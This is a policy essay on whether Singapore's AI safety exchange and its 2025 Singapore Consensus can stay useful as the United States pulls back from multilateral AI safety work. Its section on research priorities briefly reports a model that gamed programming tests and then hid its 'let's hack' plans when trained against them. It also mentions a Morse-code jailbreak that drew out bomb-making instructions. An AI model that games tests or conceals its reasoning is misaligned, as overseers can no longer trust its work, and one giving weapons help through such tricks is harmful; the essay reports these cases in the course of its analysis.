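# Whether Singapore's AI safety convening can survive the US withdrawal from multilateral AI safety

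## What Singapore convenes and what the United States withdrew from

Singapore's government hosted the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE) in April 2025 and again in May 2026. American, Chinese and other researchers meet there to agree on which problems in AI safety most need work. Each meeting produces a non-binding report on those priorities, called the Singapore Consensus. AI safety here means keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend and cannot stop.

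Both meetings took place while the US government was turning away from international work under the name "AI safety", which gives Singapore reason for concern. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. If either country's researchers stayed away, the others would be setting priorities for systems that they mostly do not build. The meetings' future value therefore depends a good deal on exactly what the United States has left, and that history is more complicated than the headlines suggest.

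### What a convenor can and cannot do

Convening means hosting a meeting and shaping its agenda, guest list and output. Whoever writes the agenda decides which questions the experts discuss, and whoever edits the closing report decides how much of their disagreement it includes. But a convenor cannot require anyone to attend or to act on the report.

Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends. Track 1 meetings include only officials, track 2 meetings include only private experts, and track 1.5 meetings include both. Officials speak carefully because they can commit their governments, so private experts can explore ideas more freely.

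The ISE comes closest to track 1.5. A government hosts it, and Davies reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that the first one drew staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States and China. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, where senior scientists meet and sign joint statements, are an example of track 2. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed those from Beijing and Venice.

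A government can withdraw its officials from a track 1 process at short notice. It has much less control over a professor at MIT or a safety researcher at Anthropic, who can attend a meeting in Singapore regardless of White House policy. A meeting can therefore keep its American participants after losing US government support, but fewer people there will be able to take its conclusions to someone with authority.

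AI safety institutes do not fit neatly into these categories. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to evaluate them, so their staff are officials who do technical work. That makes them useful guests at a meeting meant to include both officials and technical experts. Some of these bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, and Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of a Security Council debate, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy claimed that the institute has more dedicated researchers than anywhere else in the world.

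Singapore builds no frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, told Davies that Singapore hosted because of the timing. He said a summit in Paris in February 2025 had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", the next summit was a year away, and Singapore's government saw a chance to show that agreement existed.

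The rest is inference, though straightforward. A country that gets its most advanced AI from abroad carries the risks but has almost no say in how the developers manage them. A meeting where those developers discuss research priorities is one of the few places where it can get a say, and is inexpensive to host. Singapore can also attract participants more easily because it has no laboratory competing to build the most advanced AI. If Washington or Beijing hosted, the other side would ask what the host's companies stood to gain from the agenda. Singapore's government also regularly joins international initiatives. It has a place on the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members that pairs heads of government with technology executives, and in December 2025 it joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Joining Pax Silica may weaken its standing as a neutral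 host.

The host also has to choose topics in areas of mutual interest, meaning safety research that rivals can share because it helps all of them and gives little competitive advantage. Tegmark made the same point about the companies that came to Singapore, saying "they don't have to share their secret sauce".

### Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 and 2024

The United States helped start the process it later left. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, including China and the United States. The signatories acknowledged potentially catastrophic risks from AI and promised to cooperate on research, risk assessment and mitigation. President Joe Biden established the US AI Safety Institute that month, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from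 AI Safety Institute*. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a recurring survey of the scientific evidence, under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, and the United States joined its Seoul Declaration. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, later told the Security Council that the declaration's three guiding visions were safety, innovation and inclusion. Safety had been in the title of the Bletchley summit six months earlier, but in Seoul it was one aim among several. France and India then left it out of the names of the next two summits, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

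The US government did not choose those names. Some of the drift away from safety began before Donald Trump returned to office, and some of it would probably have happened without him. The process was already less substantial when his administration left it than when Biden's joined.

### Paris, February 2025

Vice President J.D. Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity" (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* quotes a harsher line from the same speech: "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

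The United States also declined to sign the summit's joint statement, though more than 60 nations did (Associated Press, 2025). This refusal is easy to overinterpret. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the leaked draft as vague, with no firm commitments and only a passing allusion to the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a report in the Times that the US had insisted on keeping existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently cripples it), the environmental impact of AI, and the United Nations out of the text. If the Times report is correct, the US negotiated over the wording and then declined to sign anyway.

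Britain also refused to sign, but it objected that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance, which is close to the opposite of the American complaint. Davies reports that experts had called the declaration "devoid of any meaning", and that the countries that refused cited this emptiness rather than opposition to AI safety. That explanation is believable for Britain but hard to reconcile with Vance's speech. The speech is much better evidence of the American position than the missing signature, since a government that cared a great deal about safety could also have thought the Paris text not worth signing.

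### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, June 2025

The change then reached the US AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. In March 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members.

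On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST. The new mission, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), consists of six tasks, which in shortened form are:

- Develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards.
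- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour.
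- Work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations.
- Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help to secure US dominance of international AI standards.

The statement uses the word "safety" only in the centre's old name. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but most of the duties he gave the centre concern national security.

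Commentators disagreed about whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was a new institution or the old one renamed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece a month later, saw a shift in the vision of AI governance, from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

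MacKenzie looks right about testing so far. The old institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons are among the risks that people worried about AI safety had wanted a government to test for. But the phrase "demonstrable risks" leaves a gap, because nobody can fully demonstrate the loss of human control over an AI system until it has happened.

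Carvao has the stronger argument on international work. None of the six tasks mentions joint research with other countries' institutes, although the international network of those institutes has continued, also under a new name. The only task that concerns foreign governments is to defend American companies from them. A CAISI scientist could still do useful work in Singapore under this mandate, but the trip would not fit easily under any of the centre's listed duties.

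CAISI's position within the US government is also less secure than its list of agreements might suggest. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and left NIST in a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the framework would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

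### The AI Action Plan and the Security Council, July to September 2025

In July 2025 Trump released America's AI Action Plan. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 24 September that it had three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and "leading international AI diplomacy and security".

He then described an American policy abroad that was largely about exports. American AI would become the world's "gold standard", and allies and trade partners would build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" with secure American technology. An export programme would sell them the full stack, meaning all the layers of an AI system as one package. The administration clearly wanted customers and allies overseas, but it did not want common rules.

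The sentence that most people quote from Kratsios's speech exists in two versions that differ by one word. In the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* and in Axios (2025), he "totally" rejects efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The automatic transcript and the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, have "centralized control in global governance of AI". Neither UN text is an official record. If he said "and", he rejected global governance outright, but if he said "in", he might have rejected only a centralised form of it and left room for a looser one.

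Five months later in New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He added that the administration had said so many times.

In another passage of the September speech, which may matter more for Singapore, Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he called dangers to progress. The first Singapore Consensus, as Davies describes it, includes research on testing for dangerous behaviour, with scenarios in which AI operates outside human control. The Consensus governs nobody, so its form should not trouble an administration that objects to global governance, but part of its subject matter is close to what Kratsios was dismissing.

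On 25 September the United Nations still launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum for governments and others, as described in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The day before, China's delegate had told the Security Council that Beijing supported a central role for the UN, and had mentioned its proposal for an AI cooperation organisation, which later became WAICO. Like Washington, Russia showed some resistance. Its delegate doubted that AI as a general topic belonged before the Security Council, and complained about the number of Western states on it.

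### Who backed the 2026 International AI Safety Report

Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. The first edition had listed the Department of Commerce by name. American officials gave feedback on earlier versions of the second edition but did not sign the final one. Their reasons are unclear. They may have disliked the contents, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international arrangements. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

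The published counts of supporters overstate the damage. The 2025 Singapore Consensus gives 33 as the number of governments behind the first report, and the 2026 Consensus gives 29 national governments for the current one, an apparent loss of four in a year.

The number of countries backing the International AI Safety Report almost certainly fell by one, from 30 to 29, rather than by four, from 33. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that his mandate came from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and the UN, which makes 33. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations and the same three organisations, which makes 32. The figure of 33 therefore includes the organisations, while the figure of 29 leaves them out. The American departure would explain a drop of one, although the totals cannot rule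 out that some other country left while another joined.

Backing the report also involves less than it sounds. Each of the 29 nations nominated a representative to its Expert Advisory Panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The United States did not back the report and presumably nominated no one. More than 100 experts still contributed, and no other government visibly followed the United States in withdrawing, which is mildly encouraging for anyone running a safety process without US support.

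In the same week, the United States and China also opted out of a declaration on AI in warfare. About a third of the countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, agreed to it on 5 February, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). An earlier American administration had launched its own political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement, so the reluctance was not only about AI.

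### New Delhi, February 2026

The US delegation to the AI Impact Summit was senior. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios led the delegation, which included Ambassador Sergio Gor and two under secretaries, Jacob Helberg from the State Department and William Kimmitt from Commerce. The document describes the themes of Kratsios's speech as American leadership, AI adoption, and the rejection of global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

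Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, presented this as a continuation of Vance's effort in Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

The offer to other countries had become more concrete since September. eeNews Europe describes schemes under the American AI Exports Program, including a National Champions Initiative that would bring selected firms from partner nations into customised export packages, and a Tech Corps that would be a new initiative of the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service. Kratsios urged partners to seek strategic autonomy and rapid adoption instead of full self-sufficiency, keeping sensitive data within their borders and building on American technology. Plenty of governments without a frontier laboratory will take the deal, though one may doubt how sovereign a country is when its AI runs on another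 country's chips and models.

The United States then endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which complicates any account of steady US withdrawal since the Paris summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, including the United States and China. More countries apparently signed later, because the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports 89 countries and the EU, including every member of the G7. The preamble calls for "further international cooperation", according to the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The signatories also described secure and trustworthy AI as the foundation of public trust.

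The United States signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. The New Delhi declaration has only voluntary initiatives, with no concrete commitments, and is largely about access, growth and development, so an American official could endorse it in the same week as a speech against global governance. Brookings (2026) cautiously concluded that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation even as it opposes formal governance structures. One endorsement is weak evidence for this, and the United States refused the Paris statement even though it was hardly binding either. But if that reading is right, it is good news for Singapore, whose meetings are voluntary and nonbinding by design.

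Fortune (2026) reports that leading frontier companies also endorsed voluntary commitments in New Delhi, which the Indian government announced, and that India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines. The meeting, hosted by a third country, thus produced a safety text, a company pledge and a new member for an American coalition in a single week.

### Whether "retreat" is the right word

The phrase "a full-scale American retreat" from AI safety conflates several things the US government has done. The German Marshall Fund uses it to describe European perceptions, which are understandable after Vance's speech and the March instructions from NIST.

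The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, withdrew its support from the International AI Safety Report and rejected any UN-led governance of AI. But it mostly withdrew its endorsement and sent less senior officials, and it kept attending meetings. Its officials commented on drafts of the report but would not sign it. When the UN's Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states, the United States took part at what Tanner and colleagues call the working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

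The United States has kept other work but now calls it security. CAISI tests frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and has agreements with more developers than its predecessor had. The technical questions, such as how to find out what a model can do and how far to trust the test, overlap heavily with those in safety research. This overlap is probably Singapore's most promising opening, since a researcher who isn't allowed to put "safety" in a job description can still compare evaluation methods with a colleague from abroad.

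The administration has also started its own initiatives. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other nations signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Together with the export programme, this is more AI diplomacy than Washington was doing in 2023. In September 2026 the administration added direct talks with Beijing.

So "retreat" describes US policy on multilateral safety work, but not US AI diplomacy as a whole, which has expanded in other areas. Pax Silica is about supply chains, and Fortune describes it as an effort to counter China, so it cannot do what the ISE does. An export programme is not a suitable forum for exchanging views on loss of control. No American initiative had taken over Singapore's role by the summer of 2026, and only the talks with Beijing could compete for it.

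### Three questions and two arguments

Whether a meeting like Singapore's keeps its value depends on the answers to three questions, which apply to every case from the 2025 exchange to the direct talks between Washington and Beijing.

- **Do both sides still attend?** The two sides are the Americans and the Chinese, and it matters who comes. Officials, company researchers and university scientists carry different weight at home, and a delegation can shrink from officials to academics while the list of countries stays the same.
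- **Does anyone use the output?** Use means that a funder, a laboratory, an institute or a government does something it would not otherwise have done. A friendly mention in a speech is not enough, and neither is a citation in another consensus document.
- **Would the exchange happen elsewhere if Singapore stopped?** Scientists already meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The UN dialogue has a second session in New York in May 2027, though its current mandate ends there. If the same people would have the same conversation in another city, Singapore's contribution is the hotel booking.

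The answers can differ. Everyone might attend a meeting that changes nothing, and a meeting that draws fewer people each year might still be the only place where a particular Chinese engineer and a particular American engineer ever talk.

People who weigh those answers tend towards one of two views, both of which start from the American position. Axios warned in September 2025 that if AI disasters come, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with them. The crisis argument is that rivals in an emergency need trusted contacts and a venue they both accept, which can't be arranged in a week, so a meeting that produces little in quiet years may be most valuable when official channels fail. The marginality argument is that Washington, Beijing and a handful of companies make the decisions that matter and can talk to each other directly, so a nonbinding list of research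 priorities from a third country changes very little.

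## The 2025 exchange: how rivals agreed on research priorities

The first ISE was a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, organised it with support from the digital ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. The discussions built on the International AI Safety Report and on a set of questions from the first conference in the same series, which the government held in 2023.

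In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), the digital minister told participants that Singapore would hold a general election in exactly seven days, an odd time for a government to host scientists. She also mentioned an international conference that was bringing some 8,500 people to the country. That may explain the timing, since many of the researchers Singapore wanted would have been there anyway.

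### How the committee drafted the report

Eight academics formed the planning committee. Three worked at American universities (Dawn Song and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Max Tegmark at MIT), two at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin), two at the Quebec AI institute Mila (Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj), and one, Luke Ong, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They prepared a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several revisions. The final version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), is dated 8 May.

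Most of the text was probably uncontroversial before the meeting began, since a hundred people had only twelve days to agree on it. The committee had compiled it from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NIST and Britain's institute. Many participants were commenting on a summary of what their own employers had published.

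Singapore had considerable influence over the wording, since two of the five writing coordinators, Vanessa Wilfred and Lee Wan Sie, worked for IMDA. The others were Tegmark, Stephen Casper of MIT and Sören Mindermann of Mila. No coordinator came from a Chinese institution, so Chinese researchers could shape the text only through their two committee seats and their comments.

More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. The list of contributors consists mostly of researchers, company staff and technical officials, though Davies called them "leaders". It includes people from Microsoft and xAI, as well as from OpenAI and the other companies Davies named. The Chinese contributors came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and the consultancy Concordia AI. None came from a large Chinese technology company.

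The AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and Singapore were also represented. The list includes no US federal agency, not even the US AI Safety Institute, and the one American official worked for New York City. A federal official may have attended without contributing. But on this evidence, the first ISE was a track 1.5 meeting for Britain and Japan, and closer to track 2 for the United States and probably for China. The US government therefore had little involvement to withdraw.

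Contributors gave their views in their individual capacities, according to a note beneath the organisers' names, and those views do not necessarily reflect their employers'. An OpenAI researcher could therefore endorse work on keeping AI under human control without committing OpenAI to fund any. This rule makes it much easier for a Tsinghua professor and an xAI adviser to put their names to the same document, but it also means that nobody can hold Tsinghua or xAI to its contents.

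### What the contributors agreed to study

The contributors sorted AI safety research into three areas, following the engineering principle of defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses.

*Risk assessment* covers how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Current tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. The research topics include better tests, "uplift studies" that compare what people can do with and without an AI system's help, and secure facilities for outside auditors. Ideally, these facilities would let auditors test a model without getting direct access to its parameters or revealing to the developer exactly which tests they ran.

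*Development* is about building systems that behave as intended. A developer has to specify the behaviour it wants, check that people would be happy with the result, build the system and then verify that it meets the specification. Each step can go wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. If anyone can download a model's parameters, a few dozen steps of extra training on harmful data can often undo its safeguards.

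*Control* deals with systems after they have been built. It includes monitoring, off-switches, human overrides and methods for using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The contributors also included ecosystem-wide measures, such as watermarks for AI-generated content and logs of what AI agents do, and research on how society could withstand AI-enabled disruption.

The contributors agreed that someone should do the research that might settle how dangerous AI is, though they disagreed about the danger itself. On loss of control, the Consensus repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider it implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely. Focusing on research is a sensible way to get a joint text out of people who disagree, and probably the only way to do it in one day.

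They also excluded policy research. The list covers how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but not who should have to run the tests, what should happen to a company that ignores the results, or whether anyone should slow down AI development. The contributors conceded that technical solutions are "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

Engineering and policy are harder to separate than this suggests. The control topics include methods for tracking where AI hardware goes, "both legal and illegal", and mechanisms built into chips that could help verify compliance with international agreements. Washington restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, so the US Commerce Department would presumably be one of the first users of a technique for tracing smuggled ones.

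### Why rivals might share safety research

The case for sharing rests on the idea of areas of mutual interest, for which the contributors relied on Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The argument has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders, so a country cannot protect itself by managing only its own systems.
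2. A serious failure in a rival's AI is therefore bad for you, even if it also sets the rival back.
3. Some safety research makes such failures less likely without doing much to help the rival compete.
4. People can tell in advance which research that is.

If all four hold, rivals should share that research even while they compete on everything else.

The first premise is fairly well supported. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the United States and China already cooperate to combat money laundering through cryptocurrencies, and that in November 2024 their presidents agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

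The Consensus overstates the second premise when it claims that "no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur". A government might welcome an incident that embarrassed a rival's leading company, as long as the damage didn't spread. But the argument holds as long as the claim is true of the worst incidents, such as a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help, and for those it looks right.

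The third premise has a good Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Most of the paper concerns the fourth premise. Bucknall and colleagues propose checking any joint project for four risks:

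- It could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their harmful abilities.
- It could help the rival more than it helps you.
- It could expose other sensitive information, for instance about weapons or national infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

They then rated four kinds of work against these risks.

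| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

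Protocols are the safest area for rivals to work on together because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification mechanisms, which confirm claims about an AI system or a data centre, are also relatively safe because the parties can decide beforehand what to check, though an inspector might still see more of a data centre than its owner would like. Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains specialist knowledge about biological weapons. Shared infrastructure is riskier still because a computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train harmful models.

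These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, made without a scoring method, and no area is rated worse than moderate. None of the 22 researchers lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so people on one side wrote this argument about the rivals' common interests. Five of them, including Bengio and Mindermann, also worked on the Consensus, so its reliance on the paper is not much of an independent endorsement. The most important limitation is that the researchers did not try to assess the benefits of cooperating in each area. The ratings can therefore show that sharing something has little downside, but not that it is worthwhile.

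The Consensus also slightly overstates the paper's support when it cites it for the claim that certain risk evaluations are areas of mutual interest. Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations to be one of the harder areas. In a later, more careful passage, the contributors suggest that a country might want to warn others when it finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but they add that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

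### A threshold and a training method

The contributors' first example of an area of mutual interest is a carefully defined risk threshold, the point at which a developer must act on a danger. An American and a Chinese laboratory might agree, for instance, that neither will release a model that lets untrained people carry out serious cyberattacks unless it has safeguards that reliably stop them.

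Agreeing on this sentence carries little risk. The wording reveals no secrets, and both laboratories learn the same thing from it, none of which helps them build a better model. Each side could still push for a threshold that the other's models would reach first, and Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use international standard-setting to advance their own interests.

By comparison, sharing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would fail the first two checks if only the American laboratory had the method, though in reality everyone in the field now knows it. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at doing what users ask, which is what they pay for. The Chinese laboratory would therefore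 get a safer and more competitive model, while the American laboratory would get nothing it did not already have. Sharing might still be right if the unsafe Chinese model were dangerous enough, but a framework that covers only the downsides of sharing cannot settle that.

The threshold therefore looks easy to share, but it is not much use alone. Two laboratories can agree on the same wording, measure it in completely different ways, and each find that its own models fall below the threshold. To prevent that, they need a common test, which is harder to share. A good test has to find the most a model can do, and the techniques for doing that can also be used to improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks. Testers found it valuable, and some developers now build it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A realistic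 cyber test might also require details of infrastructure that a country wants to protect.

Much of the value of what is easiest to share therefore depends on something harder to share. This suggests that the areas of mutual interest are smaller, or at least less useful, than a list of topics makes them look, though it does not refute the argument for them.

### The comparison with Boeing and Airbus

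The contributors cite aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus as an example of competitors that cooperate on safety information and standards. They later suggest that AI companies and countries could share information about serious incidents, just as manufacturers "voluntarily share data about aircraft accidents".

The comparison gets the motive right. If passengers become afraid of flying after a crash, every manufacturer loses business, whoever built the aircraft.

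But Boeing and Airbus answer to outside regulators and investigators, so they do not rely on goodwill. Boeing needs European approval to sell its aircraft in Europe, and Airbus needs American approval to sell in the United States. When an airliner crashes, official investigators examine it under international rules, and the manufacturer's home country has a right to take part. The findings normally become public, so neither company decides whether its competitor learns why its aircraft crashed. The two companies also come from allied economies, whereas the United States and China are rivals.

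AI developers have nothing comparable. The main evidence of an AI incident may be a log file on the developer's own servers, whereas a crash leaves wreckage, and no accident investigator can demand such files from both American and Chinese companies. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents the press didn't report. They suggest that countries could begin with something as basic as agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident".

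The permissive action links are a better precedent. Washington shared this safety technology with Moscow because it expected to be safer as a result, even though the two had no common regulator or investigator. But the links were a single, simple device, and sharing them did not require the United States to trust anything the Soviet Union said. Incident reporting only works if participants keep reporting honestly when it embarrasses them. Aviation maintains honest reporting through institutions that AI does not have. Designing such institutions is a policy question, and the Consensus leaves it out.

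### Whether the agreement was too easy

One could object that the Consensus was easy to agree on because a broad list of research topics commits nobody to anything.

The contributors tried to be "inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions", and their list covers most of what AI safety researchers were already working on, from watermarks to mathematical proofs of safety. It does not rank the topics, attach budgets to them or name any that deserve less money, so it is hard to call them priorities. There was very little to object to, because the exchange excluded policy and everyone spoke for themselves. Most of the hundred contributors were also researchers, and such a group will usually agree that more research is needed.

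American and Chinese scientists were already working together before Singapore convened them. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and co-authors do not normally draw up a common agenda with officials present.

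IMDA officials argue in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that rivals need a common vocabulary before they can agree on anything harder, and describe the Consensus as "a common language for international collaboration". Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views and then work separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. By these definitions, the Consensus is coordination. That is a modest aim, but it avoids most of the risks in Bucknall and colleagues' table because nobody hands over a model or a data centre.

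An American and a Chinese official could both promise to "cooperate on verification" and mean very different things. The glossary in the Consensus defines verification as providing evidence that a system meets its specification, which a developer can do in its own office. Bucknall and colleagues also use the word for checking whether a country is complying with an international agreement, which might involve foreign inspectors in a data centre.

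The Consensus does not fully solve this problem. Its introduction lists "certain verification mechanisms" among the areas of mutual interest and cites Bucknall's paper for it. "Verification" seems to have a broader meaning there than in the glossary a few pages later.

The reply is right that an agreed definition of loss of control, and an acknowledgement from both American and Chinese scientists that it deserves research, are worth having, because governments may one day need to discuss it in a hurry. But the objection to the word "priorities" still holds, because the contributors produced a good survey of the field and left funders to decide which research to pursue.

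### Who used the list

A vocabulary or a map is valuable if people use it, and the evidence that anyone outside Singapore's own process did so is thin.

There are signs that the Consensus has received attention, but none of them show that it led anyone to do something they would not otherwise have done. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists the Consensus among its resources (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). A month after the exchange, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations discussed how to advance the science of AI safety at a closed-door meeting (Teo, *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, 2025). Singapore chaired that meeting too, so the choice of topic is weak evidence of demand elsewhere. In February 2026, the moderator of a panel of ministers and officials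 mentioned the Consensus in a question to Minister Josephine Teo (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026).

The IMDA officials hoped the Consensus would help Southeast Asian countries coordinate their research and regulation. They also describe separate regional projects, such as guides to AI governance and a contest to test models in local languages, but do not claim that any of these grew out of the Consensus.

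The meeting's contributors included people from two funders, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that pays for AI safety research, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. But in the only visible link between a funder and the list, the funder influenced the list. The committee based its consultation draft partly on the priority research areas that Britain's AI safety institute had already set for a grant programme.

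This also makes later influence hard to detect. A foundation's grant for research on supervising powerful AI systems would match the Consensus, but also half a dozen older agendas. A funder may also have found the list useful without mentioning it. The clearest proof would be a joint American and Chinese project that cited the list as its starting point.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) builds on the 2025 text and opens with the case for the whole exercise. Its summary and introduction mention no grant, project or change of plan that followed from the first list, though one might expect the organisers to advertise such a result there if they knew of one. The contributors hope the new list "can inform research funding". They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough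 unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

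## The 2026 exchange: who returned and what changed

The second ISE ran from 17 to 19 May 2026 at a hotel on Sentosa, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. It is a better test of the meetings' durability than the first because every company and university on the guest list knew by then how far Washington would withdraw, while many people were still guessing in April 2025.

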